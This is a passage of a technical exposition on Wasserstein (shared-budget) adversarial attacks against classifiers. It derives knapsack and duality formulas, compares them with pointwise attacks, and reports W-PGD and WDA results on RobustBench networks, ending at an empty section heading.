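Both shared-budget attacks split an example. An attacker can do this when choosing a distribution, but not when each example must move as a whole. Without splitting, the attacker reaches an error rate of 75% under $W_1$ and only 50% under $W_2$, which is no better than the pointwise attack. The difference shrinks as the data set grows, because the greedy attack splits at most one example. With 10,000 equally weighted test images, banning splitting lowers the error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

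### What "stronger" means when the budgets differ

In the four-example case, a $W_1$ budget of 0.1 is exactly enough to move the examples at 0.1 and 0.3 to the boundary, which produces the same 50% error rate as a pointwise budget of 0.3. A $W_2$ budget of $\sqrt{0.025}\approx0.158$ is also exactly enough. Shared-budget attacks are stronger than pointwise attacks only when the two are compared at the same numerical budget, and the same number doesn't mean the same amount of movement. The pointwise attacker here has a budget of 0.3 but needs to move the inputs by only 0.1 on average.

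The same conversion is possible for any classifier. A pointwise attack with budget $\varepsilon$ turns every example with $d_i\le\varepsilon$ into an error. A greedy attacker takes these same examples first, so a shared budget just large enough to turn them all into errors gives the same error rate. For classification error, then, both kinds of attack take examples in order of increasing distance. The pointwise attack stops at distance $\varepsilon$ for any classifier, while the stopping point of the shared-budget attack depends on the distances of all the nearer examples.

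The two attacks can therefore rank classifiers differently. We can compare the classifier above, A, with a hypothetical classifier, B, that has all four examples at distance 0.31.

| Attack | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, budget 0.3 | 50% | 0% |
| $W_2$, budget 0.3 | 68.1% | 93.7% |
| $W_1$, budget 0.3 | 77.5% | 96.8% |
| $W_1$, budget 0.1 | 50% | 32.3% |

B makes no errors under the pointwise attack because every example is slightly too far from the boundary to be pushed across. An attacker with a shared budget of 0.3 can push almost all of them across by leaving a few in place and using their share of the budget on the rest. A's example at distance 2.0 is no safer from the pointwise attack than one at 0.31 would be, but it protects A under a shared budget because moving it across the boundary uses more of that budget. The conversion between budgets also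 depends on the classifier. A $W_1$ budget of 0.1 matches a pointwise budget of 0.3 for A but not for B.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright describe what a $W_1$ attack measures in terms of conditional value-at-risk, a finance term for the average of the worst outcomes. The attack can't push the error rate above $\rho$ if and only if $\rho$ times the average distance to an error, taken over the nearest share $\rho$ of the mass, is at least $\varepsilon$. For A, the nearest 77.5% of the mass has an average distance of about 0.387, and $0.775\times0.387\approx0.3$. A pointwise attack measures only how much mass lies within $\varepsilon$ of an error.

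The attacks differ most, in relative terms, when the budget is small and many examples lie close to the boundary. Suppose the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker who takes everything up to distance $t$ achieves an error rate of $t$ at a total cost of

$$\int_0^t u^p\,du=\frac{t^{p+1}}{p+1}.$$

Setting this equal to $\varepsilon^p$ gives $t=\big((p+1)\varepsilon^p\big)^{1/(p+1)}$ as long as $t\le1$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the error rate is 1% under the pointwise attack, 6.7% under $W_2$ and 14.1% under $W_1$. Dividing the budget by 100 divides the pointwise error by 100 but the $W_1$ error by only 10.

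A linear classifier that separates two normally distributed classes, a model that *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* analyses, shows a similar pattern with fewer examples near the boundary. Suppose the signed distance to the boundary has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, with negative values for misclassified inputs. The clean error rate is 2.3%. With a budget of 0.5, the greedy rule gives the following results:

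| Attack | Furthest move | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.50 | 6.7% |
| $W_2$ | 1.43 | 28.3% |
| $W_1$ | 1.86 | 44.3% |

If no correctly classified example lies close to the boundary, the attacks can rank differently at small budgets. In the four-example case, a pointwise budget of 0.01 moves no example across the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that for a small enough $W_1$ budget $\varepsilon$, the worst error rate is the clean error rate plus $\varepsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified example. Here $\eta=0.1$, so a $W_1$ budget of 0.01 gives an error rate of 10%. Under $W_2$, moving a unit of mass to the boundary uses $\eta^2$ of the squared budget, so the same budget gives an error rate of only $(0.01/0.1)^2=1\%$.

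### Duality: a price instead of a cap

The knapsack works because the 0-1 loss has only two values. For other losses, an attacker must also decide how far to move each input, since a longer move may raise the loss further. Write $J(x,y)=\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss of a fixed predictor at an example, and $V(\varepsilon)$ for its worst expected loss under a $W_p$ budget of $\varepsilon$. For $1\le p<\infty$, *Fundamental Tradeoffs* uses the duality formula

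$$V(\varepsilon)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(J(x',y)-\gamma\,d(x,x')^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The multiplier $\gamma$ sets the penalty per unit of transport. For a fixed $\gamma$, the attacker chooses each $x'$ separately, weighing the extra loss against the penalty for the move. The examples affect one another only through $\gamma$, which is low when the budget is large and high when it is small. A pointwise attack also maximises separately for each example, but it caps the distance of each move instead of penalising it.

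It is easy to see that the right side is never too small. Take any allowed attack with transport plan $\pi$ and any price $\gamma\ge0$. The attack's average cost is at most $\varepsilon^p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[J(x',y)\big]\le\gamma\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[J(x',y)-\gamma\,d(x,x')^p\big],$$

and replacing each $x'$ in the last term with the best choice for the price $\gamma$ can only raise it. Every price therefore gives an upper bound on the damage that any attack can do. The harder part of the theorem is that the best price makes the bound exact. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* takes this from work by Gao and Kleywegt, who prove it for distributions with finite support and for a broad family of spaces that includes Euclidean space.

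For the 0-1 loss, the attacker has two sensible options at each correctly classified example. Leaving it alone yields 0, and moving it to the nearest error yields $1-\gamma d_i^p$. The formula becomes

$$V(\varepsilon)=\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon^p+\sum_i w_i\max\big(0,\,1-\gamma d_i^p\big)\Big\},$$

which Ho-Nguyen and Wright use to derive the knapsack. It offers a way to check the answers for the four examples. Under $W_1$, the attacker runs out of budget while moving the example at 2.0, so the price at which this example just breaks even is $\gamma=1/2.0=0.5$. The bound at that price is

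$$0.5\cdot0.3+\tfrac14(0.95+0.85+0.70+0)=0.15+0.625=0.775.$$

The greedy attack achieves 77.5%, which is the best any $W_1$ attack can do. Under $W_2$, the break-even value of the Lagrange multiplier is $1/0.6^2\approx2.78$, and the same calculation gives 0.681. The multiplier is also the rate at which the error rate rises with the budget. Raising the $W_1$ budget from 0.30 to 0.31 adds $0.5\cdot0.01$, or half a percentage point, to the error rate.

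Duality also identifies losses for which an attacker with a shared budget can raise the risk without limit. If the loss grows faster than $d^p$ as an input moves away, it eventually outgrows the penalty $\gamma d^p$ for every $\gamma$. The supremum is then infinite, and so is the worst-case risk. This happens with the squared loss under $W_1$, but not with the 0-1 loss, which never exceeds 1.

### How small budgets are spent when the loss is smooth

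With a small budget, the gradient of the loss determines where the attacker should spend it. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, calculate how fast the worst-case loss rises as the budget grows from zero. In the form that Bai and colleagues apply to a fixed neural network,

$$V(\varepsilon)=V(0)+\varepsilon\,\Upsilon+o(\varepsilon),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_xJ(x,y)\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

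The term $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\varepsilon$ as the budget shrinks. The dual norm $\|\nabla_xJ\|_*$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance. If the attacker measures distance by the largest change to any pixel, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

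Bartl and colleagues prove the formula for $1<p<\infty$, assuming that the gradient is continuous and grows no faster than $|x|^{p-1}$. Their theorem also lets the learner choose a new predictor in response to the attack, but this does not improve the first-order term if the original predictor was the best on clean data.

The proof explains the exponent $q$. Let $g(x,y)$ be the gradient norm at an example and $m(x,y)$ the distance the attacker moves it. For short moves the average loss rises by at most about $\mathbb{E}[g\,m]$, and Hölder's inequality gives

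$$\mathbb{E}[g\,m]\le\big(\mathbb{E}[g^q]\big)^{1/q}\big(\mathbb{E}[m^p]\big)^{1/p}\le\Upsilon\,\varepsilon.$$

Bartl and colleagues make this rigorous by showing that the gradients along each move approach the gradient at its starting point as the budget shrinks. Equality in Hölder's inequality requires $m^p$ to be proportional to $g^q$. The attacker achieves it by moving each input in its steepest direction by

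$$m=\varepsilon\,\Big(\frac{g}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

When $p=2$, $q$ is also 2, and the distance an input moves is proportional to its gradient norm. As $p$ rises towards infinity, $q$ falls to 1 and the exponent to 0, so every input with a nonzero gradient moves by $\varepsilon$. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the $p=\infty$ case is a single full-size step of the gradient-sign attack, the basic move in PGD.

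Suppose four equally weighted examples have gradient norms 1, 1, 1 and 5.

| Order $p$ | $q$ | Movement where the norm is 1 | Movement where the norm is 5 | First-order rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (pointwise) | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ |
| 2 | 2 | $0.38\varepsilon$ | $1.89\varepsilon$ | $2.65\varepsilon$ |
| 1.5 | 3 | $0.10\varepsilon$ | $2.48\varepsilon$ | $3.17\varepsilon$ |

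For $p=2$, $\Upsilon=\sqrt{(1+1+1+25)/4}=\sqrt7\approx2.65$. The steep example moves by $5\varepsilon/\sqrt7$ and the others by $\varepsilon/\sqrt7$, so the mean squared movement is $\varepsilon^2$. As $p$ approaches 1, the attacker barely moves the other three examples and moves the steep one by nearly $4\varepsilon$.

The advantage of sharing a budget therefore depends, to first order, on how unequal the gradient norms are. If all four norms were 2, $\Upsilon$ would be 2 for every $p$, and the pointwise attack would do as much damage as the others.

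The case $p=1$ needs a different formula because an attacker with a small $W_1$ budget $\varepsilon$ can still move a tiny share of the mass a long way. The slope of the loss at the starting point is therefore not enough. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* instead uses the largest average slope of the loss between an example and any other point, following work by Gao, Chen and Kleywegt. For losses whose slope is bounded and stabilizes far away, the increase in worst-case risk is then exactly proportional to $\varepsilon$.

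The gradient formula cannot replace the knapsack calculation for the 0-1 loss. This loss is flat except at the decision boundary, where it jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and the formula would predict no first-order increase in the error rate. But when distances to the boundary are evenly spread, a pointwise attack raises the error rate by $\varepsilon$, and a $W_2$ attack raises it by the much larger amount $(3\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Attacks on real classifiers therefore follow the gradient of a smooth loss such as cross-entropy.

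The expansion also becomes less reliable as the budget grows, since it ignores the curvature of the loss. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends this work beyond the first-order term.

### Linear regression with squared loss

Linear regression allows exact formulas at any budget. A linear predictor outputs $\theta^\top x$, and its residual on an example is $e=y-\theta^\top x$. The attacker can move $x$, with distance measured in the Euclidean norm, but can't change $y$. For a move of fixed length $m$, the absolute residual grows most when $x$ moves parallel to $\theta$, with the sign that increases the error. This move raises the absolute residual from $|e|$ to $|e|+m\|\theta\|$.

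A pointwise attacker moves every input by the full budget, so the adversarial risk is

$$R_{\text{pointwise}}=\mathbb{E}\big(|e|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2=\mathrm{MSE}+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\,\mathbb{E}|e|+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}=\mathbb{E}[e^2]$ is the clean risk. For an attacker with a $W_2$ budget, *Fundamental Tradeoffs* obtains

$$R_{W_2}=\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2=\mathrm{MSE}+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

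The second formula follows from duality. At price $\gamma$, the attacker chooses $m$ to maximize $(|e|+m\|\theta\|)^2-\gamma m^2$. If $\gamma<\|\theta\|^2$, this grows without limit in $m$. If $\gamma>\|\theta\|^2$, the best distance and the resulting value are

$$m=\frac{\|\theta\|\,|e|}{\gamma-\|\theta\|^2},\qquad \frac{\gamma\,e^2}{\gamma-\|\theta\|^2}.$$

It remains to minimize $\gamma\varepsilon^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{MSE}/(\gamma-\|\theta\|^2)$ over the price. When neither the clean risk nor $\theta$ is zero, the minimum is at $\gamma=\|\theta\|^2+\|\theta\|\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}/\varepsilon$, and substituting it gives $R_{W_2}$. At this price each input moves by

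$$m=\varepsilon\,\frac{|e|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}},$$

so the attacker spends most on the examples that the predictor already fits worst. This is the opposite of the knapsack, where existing errors cost nothing and receive nothing. The 0-1 loss can't rise any further on an input that is already wrong, whereas a squared loss rises faster the larger the residual already is.

Suppose the residuals follow a standard normal distribution, $\|\theta\|=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The mean squared error is 1 and the mean absolute residual is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.798$. The $W_2$ risk is $1.5^2=2.25$, and the pointwise risk is $1+0.798+0.25\approx2.05$. The table shows what the two attackers do to a small and a large residual.

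| Residual | Movement, pointwise | Squared loss after it | Movement, $W_2$ | Squared loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 1.0 | 9.00 |

As with classification, the $W_2$ attacker loses its advantage if its budget is small enough. A $W_2$ budget of about 0.431 gives the same risk as the pointwise budget of 0.5. The two budgets are much closer here than in the four-example case because every move the pointwise attacker makes raises the squared loss. The $W_2$ attacker therefore gains only by moving budget from small residuals to large ones.

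The general difference between the two risks is

$$R_{W_2}-R_{\text{pointwise}}=2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}-\mathbb{E}|e|\big).$$

The gap between the $W_2$ risk and the pointwise risk is zero if all residuals have the same absolute size, and it grows when a few large residuals account for most of the clean risk. If 99% of the residuals are 0 and 1% are 10, the mean squared error is still 1 but the mean absolute residual is only 0.1. With the same budget and the same $\|\theta\|$, the $W_2$ risk is still 2.25 while the pointwise risk falls to 1.35.

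These formulas agree with the first-order expansion. The gradient of the squared loss has norm $2|e|\|\theta\|$, so $\Upsilon$ is $2\|\theta\|\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$ for $W_2$ and $2\|\theta\|\,\mathbb{E}|e|$ for the pointwise attack. In this problem, the expansion omits only the term $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$, which is the same for both attacks. It therefore underestimates each risk by that amount, 0.25 in the normal example, but gives the exact difference between them.

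When the movement of $x$ is measured in a different norm, the only change is that the dual norm of $\theta$ replaces $\|\theta\|$. Bartl and colleagues cite this 2019 result by Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, which also links the $W_2$ problem to ridge regression and the square-root lasso, two standard methods that fit $\theta$ with a penalty on its size.

Under $W_1$, the risk is infinite for every $\theta$ other than zero. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move 1% of the inputs by 50, which raises their squared losses to at least 2,500 when $\|\theta\|=1$ and adds at least 25 to the average. Moving 0.01% of the inputs by 5,000 adds at least 2,500, and the attacker can raise the average without limit by moving fewer inputs farther. A $W_1$ budget is useful only with a loss that grows no faster than linearly with distance, such as absolute error.

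### Long moves and the true label

One objection to shared budgets is that long moves can change the right answer. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. The infinite distance between examples with different labels stops the attacker from editing the recorded label, but it doesn't ensure that the label still describes the altered input.

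Pointwise attacks have the same problem when their budget is too large. But if inputs with different true labels are always more than $\varepsilon$ apart, a pointwise attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can never turn one into the other. No positive $W_p$ budget guarantees this when $p$ is finite. It only limits how much of the mass can move far. By Markov's inequality, the share that moves a distance of $t$ or more is at most $(\varepsilon/t)^p$. With a budget of 0.3 and $t=1$, this bound is 30% for $W_1$ and 9% for $W_2$, and it falls to less than one in 100,000 at $p=10$.

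How much this matters depends on the loss. For classification error, the greedy attacker makes a long move only when no shorter ones are left. Suppose that, in the four-example case, a move of more than 1 changes the true label. The $W_2$ attack moves nothing further than 0.6, so its error rate stays at 68.1%. The $W_1$ attack moves 2.5% of the mass by 2.0, and these errors should not count. Excluding them lowers its error rate from 77.5% to 75%, still well above the pointwise 50%. Most of the shared-budget advantage in this example comes from moves of 0.6, twice the pointwise limit.

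If we know the longest plausible move, we can impose a limit on each example as well as the shared limit. Let $D$ be the furthest any input may move, and set the transport cost of a longer move to infinity. Ho-Nguyen and Wright allow infinite costs, so the knapsack still applies once we remove every example with $d_i>D$. With $D=1$, the four-example attacks give 75% under $W_1$ and 68.1% under $W_2$. Lowering $D$ to $\varepsilon$ makes the shared limit redundant and turns the attack into a pointwise one.

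The difficulty is greater in regression because the true outcome can change continuously with $x$. If the true relationship is $y=\theta^\top x+\xi$ and the predictor has learned $\theta$ exactly, its output changes by the right amount when $x$ changes. Keeping $y$ fixed counts that correct change as an error, even when a pointwise attack moves $x$ only slightly. The regression formulas therefore suit attacks that corrupt a measurement without changing the object being measured. For example, a faulty reading of a house's floor area does not alter its price, so the recorded price remains the right answer however large the fault. If an attack changes the object, the cost of moving $x$ would also have to account for the resulting change in $y$.

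## What shared-budget attacks do to neural networks

The knapsack calculation requires each example's distance to its nearest error, which is hard to compute for a neural network, so an attacker has to search. The attacker can move all the test images together along the gradient of a smooth loss, or first look for an error near each image and then choose which images to move.

### Gradient steps of unequal length

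Bai and colleagues turn the first-order formula for small budgets into an attack called W-PGD. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at image $i$ and $h(g_i)$ the direction, of length 1, in which the loss rises fastest. Each step updates every image by

$$x_i\leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\Big(x_i+\alpha\,h(g_i)\Big(\frac{\|g_i\|_*}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}\Big),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Upsilon$ averages the gradient norms over the test set, as before. With $p=\infty$ and a limit on the change to each pixel, a single full-size step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and repeated smaller steps are PGD.

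The projection keeps the whole test set within the budget. For finite $p$, it computes $D$, the $p$-th power average of the distances the images have moved, and multiplies every displacement by $\varepsilon/D$ if $D$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Computing the exact Wasserstein distance would require finding the matching between original and perturbed images that minimizes this average. To save computing time, Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own perturbed version. This pairing is one possible transport plan, so it can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it, and the attack stays inside the Wasserstein ball.

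The choice of loss matters more in a shared-budget attack than in a pointwise one, because an image with a large gradient takes budget away from the others. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is already misclassified. With two labels, its slope with respect to the gap between the two scores is one minus the probability of the correct label. The slope is therefore nine times as steep for an image whose correct label has probability 0.1 as for one whose correct label has probability 0.9. Other things being equal, a $W_2$ attack would move the misclassified image nine times as far, even though moving it adds no errors.

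Bai and colleagues therefore modify the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that compares the network's scores, or logits, for different labels. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct label and $z_{(k)}$ the $k$-th highest score, their rectified version is

$$\mathrm{ReDLR}=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} & \text{if } z_y=z_{(1)},\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The gradient is zero once the network gets an image wrong, so later steps don't push that image any further. Bai and colleagues tested the three losses on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. The table gives average accuracy after each attack, including AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of pointwise attacks.

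| Attack | Largest pixel change, budget 8/255 | Euclidean distance, budget 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| $W_2$, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| $W_2$, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| $W_2$, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

In three of the four cases without rectification, accuracy was higher under the $W_2$ attack than under the pointwise attack. A perfect $W_2$ attack would always do at least as well as the pointwise attack at the same budget, so these higher accuracies result from a poor search.

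With ReDLR, the gap between the two kinds of attack widens as the budget grows. A large network from 2023, a WideResNet-70-16 with a clean accuracy of 93.26%, gave these results when the budget limited pixel changes:

| Budget | Pointwise | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.72% | 82.88% |
| 4/255 | 84.90% | 73.95% |
| 8/255 | 70.69% | 55.17% |

The ranking of the networks can also change. At 8/255, a 2021 network had a pointwise accuracy of 66.11%, lower than the 2023 network's, but its 59.34% accuracy under $W_2$ was higher. The shared budget may favor the older network, as in the comparison of classifiers A and B, but W-PGD may also have been less successful at finding the worst attack on it.

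### Finding errors first and spending the budget afterwards

W-PGD moves each image to exactly one destination and uses some of the budget on images that never become errors. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* introduces Wasserstein distributional attacks (WDA), which separate the search for destinations from the use of the budget.

The search starts from each correctly classified image and targets the three highest-scoring wrong labels for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ten for ImageNet. For each label, it takes up to 16 steps of length $\varepsilon/4$ in the direction that raises the wrong label's score fastest relative to the correct one's. When a step produces an error, the search bisects that step eight times to locate the point where the classification becomes wrong to within about $\varepsilon/1000$ along the step. It keeps the error nearest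 the original image across all the labels tried.

The second stage takes a set $Z_i$ of candidate destinations for each of $N$ images, always including the original image, and solves a linear program:

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{i,z}\,\ell(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{i,z}=\frac1N,\qquad \sum_{i,z}d(x_i,z)^p\,w_{i,z}\le\varepsilon^p.$$

Here $w_{i,z}$ is the mass that moves from image $i$ to candidate $z$, and $\ell(z)$ is the loss at $z$, computed with the label of image $i$. For classification error, this is the knapsack problem with the distances found by the search in place of the true distances. Any other attack can also supply candidates. In the experiments, the comparison attacks ran at budgets of $\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$, and 12 bisection steps then moved the misclassified images they found back towards the originals.

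Suppose an attacker has four images and a $W_2$ budget of 1, which allows the squared distances to add up to 4. The network misclassifies the images once they move by 0.4, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.5, respectively. A direct attack that moves each image by 1 uses the whole budget and achieves an error rate of 50%. Moving the first two images only as far as the boundary would use $0.16+0.81=0.97$. If the fourth image stays in place, the attacker can also move the third by 1.4, which uses another 1.96 and raises the error rate to 75%. The remaining 1.07 is enough to move 17% of the fourth image's mass across the boundary, for an error rate of 79.3%.

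Splitting an image's mass adds 4.3 percentage points here but almost nothing on a test set of thousands of images, as in the knapsack. Splitting matters mainly because it simplifies computation. If every image had to move as a whole, a general loss would require a combinatorial search over destinations. Allowing splits makes the problem a linear program, which is easy to solve.

Most of the gain comes from choosing which images to move and not moving them too far. Across the four comparison attacks and three data sets, bisection alone lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points under $W_1$ and $W_2$. Under $W_\infty$, where budget saved on one image can't be used on another, bisection made almost no difference except with W-PGD, where it lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

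*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* also mentions Partial Sinkhorn, a 2026 attack by Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos for $W_1$ budgets that preserve labels. The attack solves an entropically regularized version of the problem, which favors transport plans that spread mass over several destinations.

### Accuracy of the same networks under three budgets

The WDA experiments cover ten CIFAR-10 networks, four CIFAR-100 networks and four ImageNet networks, all from RobustBench. They use all 10,000 test images of each CIFAR data set and 5,000 ImageNet images. The budget, which limits the largest change to any pixel, is 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any tested attack reached and has a separate column for W-PGD without the second stage.

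| Network | Clean | $W_\infty$ (pointwise) | $W_2$, W-PGD alone | $W_2$, WDA | $W_1$, WDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.71% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.84% | 55.57% | 38.32% | 24.87% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 58.72% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 14.52% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
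| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 15.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

On the WideResNet-70-16, the 2023 network that Bai and colleagues tested, the two W-PGD results agree closely, at 55.57% and 55.17%. WDA lowers the same network's accuracy to 38.32% under the same $W_2$ budget. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, sharing the budget seems to lower accuracy by about 9 points when measured with W-PGD and about 30 points when measured with WDA.

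An accuracy of 0.00% under $W_1$ means that the attacker can make the network misclassify every test image by moving the images by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. The same CIFAR-100 network keeps 27.68% accuracy under a pointwise attack, which can't use budget left over from other images on the ones the network still classifies correctly.

Under $W_2$, WDA with its own search reduced average accuracy across all the networks for each data set to 29.52% on CIFAR-10, 9.08% on CIFAR-100 and 17.71% on ImageNet. These figures are 4 to 7 percentage points below the best result with candidates from another attack. Under $W_1$, the averages were 17.97%, 2.80% and 8.84%, although candidates from the pointwise minimum-margin attack lowered accuracy slightly further on CIFAR-100, to 2.43%.

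WDA's own search is sometimes weaker than other attacks. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it reduced pointwise accuracy to 58.54%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 55.54% but took about 25 times as long. On the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet ResNet-18s, the search reduced accuracy under $W_1$ to 2.03% and 1.30%, while candidates from W-PGD reduced it to 0%. A likely reason is that the search can move an image at most $16\cdot\varepsilon/4=4\varepsilon$, and the second stage can't move an image for which the search found no error.

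This limit on the search also restricts the large changes that might alter an image's true label. On CIFAR, no pixel changes by more than 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range. But the published algorithm has no step that keeps pixels within the valid range. If the code has none either, some of the errors may occur on invalid images, which may account for part of the advantage over attacks that clip pixels to that range.

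### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

As with any attack, the accuracies in these tables are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Under a shared budget, a better search that found a closer error for one image would also leave more budget for the others. The drop from 46.71% to 25.19% on one network shows how loose such a bound can be. A weak shared-budget attack can therefore make a defense look strong, as the results for cross-entropy and DLR show.

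Bai and colleagues derive an approximate bound from the other side. Let $A$ be the clean accuracy, $A_\varepsilon$ the robust accuracy, $V(\varepsilon)$ the worst-case average loss, and $C$ and $M$ the average clean losses on correctly classified and misclassified images. Then, under their assumptions,

$$A_\varepsilon\ \ge\ A-\frac{V(\varepsilon)-V(0)}{M-C}+o(\varepsilon).$$

Turning a correct answer into an error raises the loss by about $M-C$, so an attack that raises the average loss only slightly can cause few new errors. If $C=0.3$, $M=2.3$ and an attack can raise the average loss by at most 0.2, accuracy falls by at most about 10 points. With the first-order formula for $V(\varepsilon)$, computing the bound takes about one fiftieth as long as running a 50-step attack.

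The bound is not a certificate, because its proof assumes that every allowed attack changes the distribution of correctly classified inputs, and that of misclassified ones, very little relative to the budget. Taken literally, this assumption rules out an attack that shifts all correctly classified images by half the budget without causing any errors. The first-order formula also fails at larger budgets. For pointwise attacks at 8/255, some networks had a "lower bound" above the accuracy measured under AutoAttack, so it was not a valid lower bound.

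In the tests, the bound worked better at small budgets, especially for pointwise attacks. For one network, an estimated 93.1% of clean accuracy survives a pointwise attack at 2/255, compared with a measured 94.3%. Under a $W_2$ attack at 1/255, the estimate was 84.2% and the measured value was 95.8%.

The knapsack could instead give a rigorous lower bound on accuracy. If a certification method proves that no error lies within a certain distance of each image, using those distances in the knapsack gives an error rate that no shared-budget attack can exceed.

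### Why worst-case cross-entropy can rank classifiers wrongly

The worst-case value of the smooth loss that an attack follows is a poor substitute for robust accuracy. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that ranking classifiers by their worst-case loss always agrees with ranking them by robust accuracy only if the loss has the form

$$\ell(y,s)=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{the scores } s \text{ give a wrong answer for } y\},\qquad a>0.$$

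For each label $y$, the loss must equal $b_y$ for every correct answer and $b_y + a$ for every wrong one, where $b_y$ may depend on the label but $a$ may not. Cross-entropy fails this condition because it is lower for a confident correct answer than for a less confident one. "Always" here means for every finite data set, every positive budget and every measurable classifier, so a single reversal disqualifies a loss.

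A second theorem shows how severe a reversal can be. It applies if, for some input and label,

$$\inf_{\text{correct}}\ell\;<\;\inf_{\text{wrong}}\ell\;\le\;\sup_{\text{correct}}\ell.$$

In other words, the best correct answers have a lower loss than any wrong answer, but the worst correct answers have a loss at least as high as that of the best wrong ones, or arbitrarily close to it. For cross-entropy with $K$ labels, the loss approaches 0 for the best correct answers, $\log 2$ for the best wrong ones and $\log K$ for the worst correct ones. The condition also holds for the DLR loss, for ReDLR (where the corresponding values are −1, 0 and 0) and, with two labels, for the hinge loss. For any such loss and any positive budget, there are two classifiers and a data set for which the first classifier has no robust errors and the second has a robust error rate as close to 100% as one likes, yet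 the second has the lower worst-case loss.

To see how this happens with two labels, suppose classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 everywhere except at one point, where it gives 0.49. Classifier B gives the correct label 0.51 everywhere. Ninety percent of the inputs are exactly $\varepsilon$ from A's weak point and the rest are $2\varepsilon$ away. A pointwise attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can move the 90% to the weak point, so A's worst-case cross-entropy is

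$$0.9\cdot(-\log0.49)+0.1\cdot(-\log0.99)\approx0.643.$$

B's cross-entropy is $-\log0.51\approx0.673$ whatever the attacker does. A's is lower, which makes A look safer, although its robust accuracy is 10% and B's is 100%. This happens because the loss on B's low-confidence correct answers is nearly as high as the loss on A's narrow errors, and A's few confident correct answers lower its average.

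This example uses a pointwise attack, and both theorems hold for every $p$ from 1 to $\infty$, so the problem is not specific to distributional attacks. For a finite $p$, we can put all the inputs at one place and A's weak point at a distance of $\varepsilon\cdot0.9^{-1/p}$ from it. The budget then lets the attacker move exactly 90% of the mass to the weak point, which gives the same numbers. The first theorem has a counterpart for clean data, so a reversal can happen without an attacker.

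Trained networks also show reversals. Under $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_\infty$ attacks on the ordinary test set, one of the eight networks compared with the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18. The attacks used candidates that WDA had found while looking for nearby errors. A search for high cross-entropy might find larger losses, so the experiments show a reversal for these attack results but don't prove one for the worst cases.

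For each of the eight pairs, the experiments also include a single unmodified image that one network misclassifies and the other classifies correctly but with a higher cross-entropy. The second network also classifies every candidate perturbation of the image correctly, so the error rates are 100% and 0%. Leaving the image unchanged already maximizes both losses over the candidates. The images were chosen to produce this result, so they don't show how often it occurs. A practical response is to use a smooth loss to find candidates and then count errors, as WDA does.

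### Attacks on networks that hedge options

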